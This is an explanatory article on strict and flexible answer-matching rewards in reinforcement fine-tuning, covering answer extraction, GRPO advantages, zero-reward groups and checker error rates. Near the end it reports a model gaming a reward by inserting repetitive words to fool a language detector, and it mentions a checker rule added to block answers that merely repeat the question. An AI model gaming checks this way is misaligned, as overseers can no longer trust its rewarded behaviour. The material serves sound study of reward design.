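# Strict and flexible answer-matching rewards in reinforcement fine-tuning

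## How reinforcement fine-tuning turns an answer check into learning

Reinforcement fine-tuning trains a language model on its own responses. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method suits tasks that a program can score, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. Researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when it is used on such tasks.

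Before the program can mark an answer, it has to find it. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about training runs that went wrong, describes a model that writes a paragraph of working on a math problem and ends with "so the total is 42 dollars". Suppose 42 is right, but the prompt had asked for the final number in a box, written `\boxed{42}`. (This typesetting command draws a frame around its contents. Here it just gives the program one fixed place to look.) Verma's extractor, the part of the reward function that finds the final answer, returns nothing unless the response contains exactly one box. This response has no box, so there is nothing to compare against the reference answer, and it scores zero, just as it would if the arithmetic were wrong.

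Verma chose this behaviour because an extractor that searches the text for a likely number will sometimes pick the wrong one, and a model can learn to exploit the guessing. A strict reward, like this one, counts an answer only if it appears in a prescribed place, form or wording. A flexible reward accepts the answer in several places, forms or wordings. In both cases, the training algorithm receives one number per response, and the model learns from the check only through that number.

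### One training step

The model being trained is called the "policy", a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here, each action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Each step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of complete responses, called rollouts. It samples each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens, so eight rollouts for one prompt usually come out as eight different texts. The system records those probabilities because the update will need them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, or 512 responses, in each step of training DeepSeek-R1-Zero (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Zeng, Huang and colleagues used 8 rollouts per prompt when they trained ten smaller models with a similar method (*SimpleRL-Zoo*, 2025).

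The extractor then looks for the final answer in each rollout, a second piece of code compares the result with the reference answer, and the rollout gets a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than the others in its group, and uses the advantages to update the policy's weights. The updated policy generates the rollouts for the next batch.

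Because the policy in RLVR learns from text it wrote itself, the reward can favour a boxed answer only after the policy has produced one. In supervised fine-tuning, the older way of adapting a model, developers instead train the model to imitate worked responses, so a model that has never used a box is shown hundreds of boxed answers.

### From reward to advantage

A reward means little without a point of comparison. A correct answer to a problem that the policy always solves carries no news, while a correct answer to a problem it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its point of comparison from a second network, usually about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward for each prompt. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network and compares each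 rollout with the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i in a group, A_i is that rollout's advantage, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their average. Because every rollout in the group answers the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty largely cancels out.

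The algorithm applies A_i to every token of rollout i (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*). The update makes each of those tokens more likely in its context if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. To limit the change, the algorithm compares the policy's new probability for a token with the one recorded during sampling, and it stops pushing once their ratio leaves a narrow band, typically 20% either side of 1 according to Verma. Many runs also add a penalty, the KL term, that keeps the policy near a reference copy of itself.

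Now take a group of eight rollouts in which one scores 1 and seven score 0. The mean is 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.33. The successful rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, about +2.65, and each of the others has −0.125 / 0.33, about −0.38. The eight advantages sum to zero: one strong push up against seven weak pushes down. (These figures divide the squared deviations by eight when computing the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven gets +2.47 and −0.35. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on an alternative to the clipped update, lists this convention among the things on which the estimate depends, but it changes nothing in the argument here.)

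A rare success gets a lot of weight. If four of the eight answers had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +1. Subtracting the mean creates part of this gap, and dividing by the standard deviation widens it. Without the division, the lone success would have an advantage of 0.875, and each of four successes would have 0.5. The division therefore gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never gets right. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as one of GRPO's trade-offs, and Liu and colleagues count it as a bias. It helps somewhat when a policy seldom uses the box, because the one boxed answer in a group is strongly reinforced.

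What happens to the other seven depends on the check. Suppose that five of the eight rollouts reached the right number and that only one of the five put it in the box. A strict reward and a flexible one that can read all five answers then treat the same eight texts like this:

| Rollouts | Strict reward | Advantage | Flexible reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, in the box | 1 | +2.65 | 1 | +0.77 |
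| 4 correct, no box | 0 | −0.38 | 1 | +0.77 |
| 3 wrong | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.29 |

Under the strict reward, the four correct but unboxed solutions receive the same reward as the three wrong ones, so the update lowers the probability of every token in them, including the sound working. The effect is small, but it discourages correct mathematics. The rewarded rollout differs from these four in that its answer is boxed. The flexible reward separates right answers from wrong ones but does not teach the model to box them.

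Without that one box, the strict column holds eight zeros. The mean and standard deviation are then zero, and so is every r_i − mean. Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in reward programs, gives the formula in that form. Every advantage is therefore zero, and the group contributes nothing to the update, even though five of its eight rollouts contain the right answer. Eight ones would have the same effect, and either kind of group is called a zero-variance group. Verma cautions that if the run includes a KL term, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) can keep changing even when the part that depends on reward contributes nothing, so a changing loss is not evidence of learning.

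### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Whether a model that can work out 42 also puts it in a box when the prompt asks for one depends largely on its earlier training. A base model has been through only pretraining, where it learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to do what a user asks.

The difference is easy to overlook because both kinds of model produce fluent text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, points out that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Fortune (2022) illustrated this with GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well write more requests of the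 same sort, which is a reasonable continuation because such a line could easily come from a list of similar ones.

Base models often answer questions more reliably than they follow format requests. Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, gives the example of a prompt that ends "Question: What is the capital of France? Answer:". A base model may well continue with "Paris", because the pattern is common in ordinary text. A request for the same fact as a data record with one exact key and no surrounding words is harder, because the model has to identify and meet several constraints, and pretraining never specifically rewarded that. The box is also a format constraint. A base model may instead end a page of worked arithmetic with "so the total is 42 dollars", because pretraining taught it to produce ordinary text like that.

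Base models also differ a good deal from one another. Liu and colleagues gave six of them 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and had another language model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. When the prompt was only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the researchers put the question in a template, a fixed wording that sets up a conversation between a user and an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered every time without a template. Liu and colleagues suspect that their pretraining text already contained questions joined to answers. If so, "base model" is a loose label, and a training recipe that works on a Qwen2.5 base model may not work on another family.

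*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) named RLVR and applied it, with PPO, to models that had already been instruction-tuned. *DeepSeek-R1* made the approach popular two months later. Its R1-Zero model started from a base model with no supervised stage, and many open projects then copied this design.

### Solving and complying

A strict reward therefore tests two abilities at once: reaching the right answer, and putting it where and how the prompt asked. They can lie far apart. Zeng and colleagues tested their base models before any reinforcement learning, both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on IFEval, which checks whether a response satisfies explicit instructions. Some of their scores, in percent:

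| Base model | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 65.5 | 14.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 92.9 | 24.6 |

The largest model solves more than nine in ten of the GSM8K word problems but passes only about a quarter of the IFEval instruction tests. Qwen-2.5-Math-7B solves far more problems than Llama-3.1-8B but passes slightly fewer instruction tests. The GSM8K scores also depend on a program finding the answer, so they may understate what the weaker models can solve. The IFEval scores are only a rough guide to whether a model will put its answer in a box, since the test covers many kinds of instruction and a model could fail most of them and still follow this one. But Zeng and colleagues also report that many base models follow the box instruction poorly at the start of training.

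Changing the prompt can move a score just as far without changing the weights. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks, and its average score was 38.2 with the bare question, 26.5 with Qwen's own template and 0.0 with the template from *DeepSeek-R1*. An unfamiliar template may affect where the model puts its answer, but it may also harm the reasoning itself, and an average score cannot separate the two. Liu and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and they find that reinforcement learning can restore the reasoning. Either way, a score of zero under one prompt is weak evidence that a model cannot do the mathematics.

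For a strict reward that never accepts a wrong answer, the two abilities combine by multiplication:

P(reward) = P(solve) × P(comply | solve)

The last term is the chance that a rollout follows the format, given that it reached the right answer. If a policy solves 60% of its problems and boxes 2% of its correct answers, 1.2% of its rollouts earn a reward, and roughly one in ten groups of eight contains a rewarded rollout. A policy that also solves 60% but boxes 90% of its correct answers earns a reward on 54% of rollouts, 45 times as many, even though it is no better at mathematics.

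A policy that rarely boxes its answers at the start can still learn to do so under a strict check. The one boxed answer in those ten groups has an advantage of +2.65, so the update makes boxing a little more likely in the policy's other responses too. More boxed answers then earn more rewards, and compliance can keep rising without anyone loosening the check. But the policy has to produce a boxed answer first. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) found in controlled tests with an all-or-nothing reward that models which sometimes produced the target behaviour could learn to produce it reliably, while models that almost never produced it stayed at zero reward and learned nothing. A strict check can therefore teach a capable model to comply, or it can leave the model where it began, with its mathematics unrewarded.

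## How an answer-matching reward reads a response

To score a math response, the grading program extracts an answer, normalises it (puts it into a standard notation) and compares it with the reference answer. Any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. Developers configure each step separately, so a reward can be strict about where the answer appears and relaxed about its notation, or the reverse.

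Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) documents failures at all three steps. The company's public leaderboard tested open models on 1,324 hard competition problems, and its checker required each response to end with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." When one response ended with "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", the checker extracted nothing. During normalisation, it could not convert an answer of 100% into a mathematical expression. During comparison, it did not match 0.333333 with 1/3 because it made no allowance for rounding.

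Hugging Face then replaced the checker and rescored all 3,751 models. The average score rose by 4.66 points, although the models themselves had not changed. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because those models usually put their answers in a box. The published examples are correct answers that the old checker missed. Without them, the higher scores would not show that the new checker is better, since a checker that accepted everything would raise scores further. Gupta and Joshi put the effect of extraction alone at up to 10 points on the MATH dataset.

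### The strict and flexible GSM8K code

Training code is often simpler than this. Oumi, an open-source platform for training language models, adapted its reward for the GSM8K word problems from verl, a reinforcement learning library. The reward has a "strict" mode and a "flexible" mode, which extract the answer differently but compare it in the same way.

The strict mode searches the response for this pattern:

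`#### (\-?[0-9\.\,]+)`

Strict mode matches four hash signs, a space, an optional minus sign and then an unbroken run of digits, periods and commas. The hash signs come from the dataset, whose solutions put them before the final answer. For example, the sample solution in verl's *Quickstart* ends with "#### 42". If a response contains several matches, the code takes the last one. It also deletes commas, so "#### 1,000" becomes 1000. According to a comment in the code, this mode "also tests the formatting of the model".

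The extractor returns nothing for "####42", because the pattern requires a space before the number. It also returns nothing for "#### $18", because a dollar sign appears where the pattern needs a number. The code does strip dollar signs, but only after it has extracted an answer.

The flexible mode drops the hash signs from the pattern and collects every run of digits, periods and commas in the response. It takes the last run that is not a lone period as the answer. "So the total is 42 dollars" now earns the full reward.

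Small changes to that sentence make the match fail again. If the response ends "so the total is 42.", the pattern includes the final period, and the extractor returns "42.", which does not match "42". If it ends "42 dollars, as expected", the extractor returns the comma, because the code skips lone periods but not lone commas. The flexible mode also leaves commas inside numbers, so "1,000" does not match a reference stored as 1000, although the strict mode would accept the same number after the hash signs.

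Both modes finish with a plain string comparison. Neither does any arithmetic, so 42.0 is wrong if the reference is 42.

Copies of the code can add their own conditions. XTuner, another training library, has the same two patterns but searches only the last 300 characters of a response, because pattern matching on long texts is slow. Its reward function uses the strict mode, so a model that gives the right answer in the right format, such as "#### 42", can score zero if it then adds another paragraph of explanation.

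### Comparing values instead of strings

*Math-Verify*, the open-source library that Hugging Face added to its leaderboard, can establish that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, which a string comparison cannot do. It tries a list of extraction patterns, from the most specific answer format to the most general, and prefers matches near the end of the response. It then normalises the extracted answer by dropping units (10 cm becomes 10), converting percentages to decimals (10% becomes 0.1) and repairing some malformed LaTeX, the typesetting language that `\boxed` comes from.

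The library converts the result into an expression in SymPy, a Python package for algebra. It first runs quick tests, such as whether the two strings are now identical. If those find no match, it checks whether two numbers agree to a set precision, or whether the difference between two expressions simplifies to zero.

The library accepts many notations but is still strict in some ways. Its LaTeX extractor finds an expression only inside a box or between math delimiters, so it reads `\[ x = 1 \]` but extracts nothing from a bare `x = 1`. When the library is used as a reward, Hugging Face recommends turning off the repair of malformed operators so that the model is rewarded only for valid LaTeX. With this setting, the library can be stricter in training than in evaluation.

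One rule in the comparison step exists only to prevent cheating. The library accepts the interval (1, 2) when the reference is the inequality 1 < x < 2, but by default it rejects the inequality when the reference is the interval. Otherwise, a model asked to solve an inequality could earn the reward by repeating the question as its answer.

The notations a reward accepts can depend on which software is installed. The MATH reward in PyTorch's TorchRL library takes the answer from between a pair of tags and compares it mathematically with the reference answer if Math-Verify is installed. Otherwise, it strips the surrounding whitespace and compares strings. The same training script could then mark 1/2 right on one machine and wrong on another if the reference answer uses a different notation.

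### From verdict to score

After the comparison, Oumi's function gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 when it finds no answer, and an adjustable `format_score`, 0 by default, when it finds a wrong answer. verl's Quickstart uses the same values. verl's *GSM8K Example*, which also requires the hash signs, gives 0.1 when it finds a wrong answer.

A tenth of a point sounds negligible. Under GRPO it may not be. Take a group of eight rollouts in which one writes a wrong number after the hash signs and the other seven omit the hash signs altogether. The rewards are one 0.1 and seven zeros. The mean and the standard deviation are each a tenth of what they would be with a reward of 1, so the advantage is again +2.65, exactly what a lone correct answer would have earned. If one of the other seven had been correct and readable, the wrong answer would have had an advantage of −0.11. The small bonus therefore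 pushes hard towards the format in groups where no rollout earns the full reward, and hardly at all elsewhere. (verl's example trains with PPO, which does not rescale rewards within a group like this.)

A developer can also add a fixed bonus to every readable answer, right or wrong, or subtract the same amount from every unreadable one. The two methods have the same effect under GRPO because their rewards differ by a constant across the whole group, which subtracting the mean removes. A third option is to score accuracy and format separately, as Twinkle's *GSM8K Reward* does. Its accuracy function accepts either a box or the hash signs and allows a numerical tolerance, and a second function checks only the format.

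A response with no extractable answer scores 0, whether the model ignored the format or reached a length limit first. In the sample log in verl's Quickstart, which trains a small instruction-tuned Qwen model, the average score is 0.004 at the first step, or about one correct response in a batch of 256, and 0 at the next. Responses at the first step averaged about 239 tokens and none exceeded 256 tokens, which suggests that a length limit cut many of them off before they reached the hash signs.

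Commercial services offer the same choices under the name "graders". OpenAI's *Graders* lists string checks, text similarity (which includes word-overlap scores), scores from another language model, custom Python code, and a multigrader that combines several of these with a formula. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists equivalent types and, in preview, a grader that calls the customer's own server. Both services can also have the model answer in a structured data format, so the grader can read a named field instead of searching through prose.

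If a customer's Python grader crashes on OpenAI's service, the response gets a score of 0, so a bug in the grader can be mistaken for a bad answer. On Microsoft's service, the training job fails if the grader crashes too often. OpenAI is winding down its service, and according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even active existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027.

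### Five responses, four checkers

The table below shows how four checkers score five responses when the reference answer is 0.5. (GSM8K would not have this answer, because its writing guidelines, published by Surge AI, required a single integer.) Two of the checkers are Oumi's strict mode and its flexible mode, which takes the last number. "Number anywhere" gives 1 if the characters 0.5 appear anywhere in the response, as OpenAI's "like" string check does. "Value in the box" checks only the contents of `\boxed{}` and compares them with the reference mathematically.

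| Response | Strict pattern | Last number | Number anywhere | Value in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{1/2}` | 0 (finds nothing) | 0 (reads "2") | 0 | 1 |
| `#### 0.5` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (no box) |
| `The answer is 0.5.` | 0 (finds nothing) | 0 (reads "0.5.") | 1 | 0 (no box) |
| `#### 0.5 (in 3 steps)` | 1 | 0 (reads "3") | 1 | 0 (no box) |
| `Half is 0.5, so the total is 2` | 0 (finds nothing) | 0 (reads "2") | 1 | 0 (no box) |

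The first four responses are correct and the fifth is wrong. No checker scores all five correctly. A zero in the first four rows is a false negative (a correct answer marked wrong), which can slow or distort training. The 1 in the last row is a false positive (a wrong answer marked correct).

Oumi's flexible mode accepts only one of the correct responses, while its strict mode accepts two. The strict mode ignores the "3" in the fourth row because the hash signs mark which number is the answer. "Flexible" means that the code searches more places for a number, so it also picks up more wrong ones.

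The box checker is the most tolerant of the four about notation, so it accepts 1/2, but it is just as strict about where the answer appears and misses every answer outside a box. Searching for the number anywhere in the response recovers three correct responses but also rewards the wrong one. This method would accept 10.5 too, because it contains the same characters.

A better program for these five rows would look for the answer in the box first, then after the hash signs, and then use the last number. It would remove any trailing period and compare values. This would score every row correctly, but the fallback to the last number is a guess, and it would reward a wrong response that happened to end on 0.5.

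### How often checkers reject equivalent answers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured how common such errors are across four checker configurations, without using a language model. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from GSM8K, MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. A program rewrote each answer in ways that cannot alter its mathematical meaning, for example by adding a period or using a different LaTeX command for the same fraction. A checker that rejects such a rewrite is therefore wrong, and nobody has to judge the answers by hand. Other rewrites changed the meaning, to test for false positives, and some wrapped the answer in a box or a phrase. The study used 43 kinds of rewrite and produced 307,420 verdicts.

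| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Where most failures came from |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation; fractions and decimals |
| Cascade: exact string, then numeric value, then SymPy | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions; whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX extraction | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation; math-mode marks |

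Whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult notation, accounted for 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction. Both Math-Verify configurations rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a period or a line break followed it. Oumi's code, which Xin did not test, also fails when a period follows the fraction.

The cascade never rejected an equivalent rewrite that it managed to judge, but it gave no verdict on the remaining 12.7% because it crashed, ran out of time or could not parse the answer. It handled none of the unreduced fractions or sets. A training run still has to give those responses some reward, and if the developer chooses 0, they become false negatives.

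Each checker's score covers only the categories it is meant to handle, so Xin's description of the percentages as results on identical inputs is not quite right. The string normaliser's score leaves out 2,696 of the 31,266 equivalent rewrites, all of which it rejected. If every rewrite counts for every checker, the scores calculated from Xin's tables are about 87% for the string normaliser, level with the cascade, and about 42% for Math-Verify with plain expressions. The spread is then slightly wider than the published 41 points, but the string normaliser no longer leads.

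The string normaliser also does no extraction. When Xin put the answers in a box, it accepted none of them, while Math-Verify with LaTeX extraction accepted 75.1%. Xin does not count these rejections as defects, because a normaliser is meant to run after another program has extracted the answer. If a developer forgot that step, the reward function would reject every boxed answer, including correct ones.

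Xin tested Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain-expression extraction separately, but Hugging Face's documentation gives the two together as the default. A run that uses both may reject fewer answers than either of the two Math-Verify rows suggests.

False positives were rarer but followed a consistent pattern. Three of the configurations rejected every answer that was off by one. The cascade accepted all such answers when the reference was at least 10,000 and none when it was smaller. This is because it allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001.

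These percentages do not predict how many correct answers will go unrewarded in a given training run, because a real policy does not produce the 43 kinds of rewrite equally often. A checker that rejects periods inside the box has no effect on a policy that never puts them there. Oumi's flexible mode, however, could give almost no reward to a policy that nearly always ends with "The answer is 42.", even if its answers are correct.

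## Why training stops when almost no response is rewarded

If the extractor misses one correct answer, training is barely affected. But if it misses so many that whole groups score zero, those groups provide no training signal, because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group. How common such groups are depends on how often the policy solves a problem, how often it follows the format, and how many rollouts each group contains.

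### How often a whole group scores zero

Let c be the chance that a rollout reaches the right answer and f the chance that it follows the format. If the two are independent, the earlier formula for a strict reward simplifies to

p = c × f

All G rollouts in a group then score zero with probability

(1 − p)^G

For a policy that solves 40% of its problems (c = 0.4), this gives:

| Reward | p | All-zero groups, G = 8 | All-zero groups, G = 64 |
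|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, f = 0.02 | 0.008 | 94% | 60% |
| Strict, f = 0.5 | 0.2 | 17% | almost none |
| Flexible, reads every right answer | 0.4 | 2% | almost none |

The policy is equally good at mathematics in all three rows. With groups of eight, it learns from nearly every group under the flexible reward, but from only about one in sixteen under the strict reward when it rarely uses the box (f = 0.02). Larger groups help, but going from 8 rollouts to 64 takes eight times the compute per prompt and still leaves 60% of groups without a success. A group needs 87 rollouts to have a better than even chance of containing one.

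Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, calculate how small p can get before most groups carry no signal. For groups of eight, the threshold is about 0.083, so a policy with c = 0.4 needs a compliance of about 21% to stay above it. They also show that the average variance of the rewards within a group is p(1 − p)(G − 1)/G. This is 0.21 for the flexible reward in the table and 0.007 for the strict one at f = 0.02, so the reward variance available to GRPO is thirty times smaller under the strict reward.

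The product c × f equals p only if right and wrong answers are equally likely to be in the right format. A policy might use the box mainly when it writes in the style of a textbook, which could also be when it reasons best. If it boxed 4% of its right answers but only 2% of its answers overall, p would be twice c × f. If it mostly boxed quick guesses, c × f could instead be too high. Measuring f only among correct answers avoids both errors.

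### When prompts differ in difficulty

The group formula also assumes that every prompt has the same success rate p, but real training sets mix easy and hard problems. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that such a mix can only raise the share of zero-variance groups above what the average p predicts. They logged 800 groups of four rollouts while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K. All four rollouts had the same reward in 69% of the groups (55% all wrong and 14.5% all right), compared with the 32% expected if every prompt had a success rate of 25%.

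This correction matters much more for a flexible reward than for a strict one that the policy rarely satisfies. Suppose the 40% average comes from equal numbers of two kinds of problem, and the policy solves 80% of its attempts at one kind and none at the other. Under the flexible reward, the share of all-zero groups rises from 2% to 50%, because the policy never solves half the prompts. Under the strict reward with f = 0.02, the share stays at 94%. When p is tiny on every prompt, a group's chance of containing a success is close to G × p, so the share of all-zero groups depends almost entirely on the average p. Loosening the reward therefore produces fewer additional groups with a success than the table suggests.

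Compliance can also vary between prompts. If 2% of prompts always got a boxed answer and the rest never did, 98% of groups would score zero, and the policy would receive reward for boxing its answer on only a few problems.

A checker's mistakes appear to cluster by prompt. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight responses from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and found a correlation of 0.53 between checker errors in the same group. By a standard survey-sampling formula, eight rollouts then provide about as much information on those errors as 1.7 independent ones would. The clustering was strong for fractions and square roots, and almost absent for units. Xin notes that shared difficulty may explain part of the correlation, because it pools easy and hard prompts.

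In the same data, an exact string match rewarded 24.7% of responses and left 67.0% of groups with no variance, compared with the 10.4% predicted from the average reward rate. The most lenient of Xin's four checkers, which also handled fractions, percentages and reordered sets, still left 64.8% with no variance. All four used the same extractor, which looked for a boxed answer first and then in other places. So when the extractor can already find a model's answers, accepting more notations gives variance to few additional groups. The large gains in the table come from finding answers that the strict reward does not extract at all.

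### How a rare success restarts learning

An all-zero group wastes computation, but a training step combines many groups. A step might have 512 rollouts, the number DeepSeek used, split into 64 groups of eight. At p = 0.008, about four of those rollouts earn a reward. Although 94% of the groups contribute nothing, 98% of steps contain at least one rewarded rollout and so give the policy some signal.

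The few successes also get a lot of weight. In a group of G rollouts, a lone success has an advantage of √(G − 1), which rises from +2.65 in a group of eight to +7.9 in a group of 64. The rewarded rollouts come from different problems and contain different mathematics, but they all contain the box. Their updates therefore reinforce the same few tokens, and the habit of boxing answers can spread to prompts for which no response has been rewarded.

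Each group of eight that contains a success raises compliance, which makes later successes more common. If compliance rises from 2% to 10%, the share of groups with a success rises from 6% to 28%. In such a run, the reward can stay near zero for a long time before it rises steeply.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how far a policy can recover from a reward that rejects nearly everything. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimals, using four rollouts per question and 256 per step. In one experiment, the reward rejected any correct response that a language detector classified as English. It initially rejected close to 100% of correct answers, yet both models recovered. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but inserted repetitive words that caused the detector to misclassify its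 responses.

Egashira and colleagues also tried two milder rules based on `\[`, the LaTeX mark that opens a displayed formula. The first rejected correct answers that contained the mark, and the second rejected correct answers that lacked it. After 500 steps, Qwen solved 85.2% of test problems under the first rule and 85.1% under the second, compared with 85.6% under an accurate reward. OLMo solved 93.0% under the first rule but only 84.6% under the second, compared with 93.5% under the accurate reward. They describe these runs as delayed, but OLMo was still about nine points behind under the second rule when the run ended.

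Group size can also determine whether a run improves much in the time available. With groups of four, Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs rose only from 25.5% to an average of 28.4% in 200 steps. With groups of eight, the average was 81.7%, and all seven runs finished within about a point of each other. Group size was not the only difference, because the runs with larger groups had a limit of 192 tokens per response instead of 256 and accumulated gradients differently.

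On 200 GSM8K questions with up to 512 tokens per response, the untrained model solved 81.4%, but it scored only 25.5% in the main evaluation, which looked for the answer after the hash signs. Much of the improvement in the successful runs may therefore have come from learning to finish within the token limit and mark the answer, rather than from better arithmetic.

### A noise model for strict and flexible rewards

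Researchers often summarise an unreliable reward with two error rates. The false-positive rate ρ+ is the chance that a wrong answer earns the reward, and the false-negative rate ρ− is the chance that a right answer does not. On average, a right answer then earns 1 − ρ− and a wrong one earns ρ+. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ−

A perfect reward has J = 1, a reward assigned by coin toss has J = 0, and a reward that favours wrong answers has a negative J. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any reward that right and wrong answers receive equally, so the signal that separates them is multiplied by J. Gupta and Joshi note that this scaling is exact when the advantage is computed only by subtracting the mean, and that dividing by the standard deviation adds another factor.

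For a strict reward that accepts no wrong answers, ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 1 − f, so J = f. At f = 0.02, subtracting the mean alone would make the signal 50 times weaker than with a perfect reward. Dividing by the standard deviation recovers some of this loss, because rewards that rarely vary have a small standard deviation. With c = 0.4, the signal would be about 9 times weaker in a very large group. In groups of eight it would be about 36 times weaker, because most groups contain no rewarded response and so have no variation to rescale. A flexible reward that misses 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones looks far better, with J = 0.85. This comparison ignores what happens if the policy learns to produce the wrong answers that the flexible reward accepts.

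Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO around J. It predicts that noise slows learning but does not change where learning ends, as long as J is positive, while a negative J drives the policy towards wrong answers. To test it, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems for 1,410 steps and flipped the rewards at random. The model began at about 12.8%. Each row averages five runs:

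| J | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction at J = 0, as the model predicts. There is less support for the claim that otherwise only its speed changes. The reward that rejected 70% of right answers led to a gain of 3.2 points, compared with 8.0 for the accurate reward, and 1,410 steps are too few to tell whether the gap would close. Rad and colleagues leave this question open. The results in the two rows with J = 0.3 also differ, so J does not capture everything about the errors.

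This model assumes that random flips affect every right answer equally, so the policy can do nothing to avoid them. A strict format rule violates that assumption because it accepts every right answer in a box. A policy that learns to box its answers can raise J from 0.02 to nearly 1 during the run. Qwen recovered in the same way from a reward that rejected English. J at the start of training therefore measures how weak the first signal is, but it does not predict whether the policy will learn to strengthen it.

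### When slower means never

In Rad and colleagues' model, a policy with any chance of success eventually learns. If the only success that counts is a right answer in the right format, p grows at the rate

dp/dt = η × [p(1 − p)]^1.5

where η is the learning rate and t is training time. From p = 0.008, the policy takes about seven times as long to reach 0.5 as it does from p = 0.2. From p = 0.00004, which is what c = 0.4 gives when the policy boxes one right answer in 10,000, it takes about a hundred times as long. Only p = 0 stays where it is forever.

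The equation, however, describes an average over infinitely many samples. A real run draws a limited number of whole responses and cannot learn from a success it never draws. At p = 0.00004, the first reward arrives after 25,000 rollouts on average, or about 49 steps of 512. If the policy boxes only one in a million of its right answers, the average wait is 2.5 million rollouts. About 90% of 500-step runs would then end without a single reward, so the average over many runs would show some learning even though most runs learned nothing.

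The equation also overestimates how fast a model learns with small groups. At p = 0.008, it gives a success an advantage of about +11 because it uses the true standard deviation of the rewards, but a lone success in a group of eight can get at most +2.65. The equation errs in the other direction by treating each prompt separately, since learning to box the answer on one problem can help on all the others. It therefore explains why the flat stretch is long better than it predicts how long it will last.

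More training does not always make up for a slow start. A KL term pulls the policy back towards its reference copy, usually the starting model, even when a group's rewards are all zero. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, such a run settles where this pull balances the push from the reward, which can be close to where training began if J is small. Many runs, including Egashira and colleagues', also lower the learning rate during training, so a policy that starts producing the format late gets only small updates from then on.

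A run can also start better and later reach the point where almost no response is rewarded. Aphale and Liu trained five versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked coding solutions, each for a different length of time, before applying GRPO with groups of eight responses. The version trained longest had the highest accuracy before GRPO, 18.7%, but its outputs varied the least. In the run they describe in detail, its first-attempt accuracy was 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200. At 2.0%, about 85% of groups would have no rewarded response. Its chance of solving a problem within ten attempts fell from 53% to 18% between the same two steps, then recovered to 33% by step 400.

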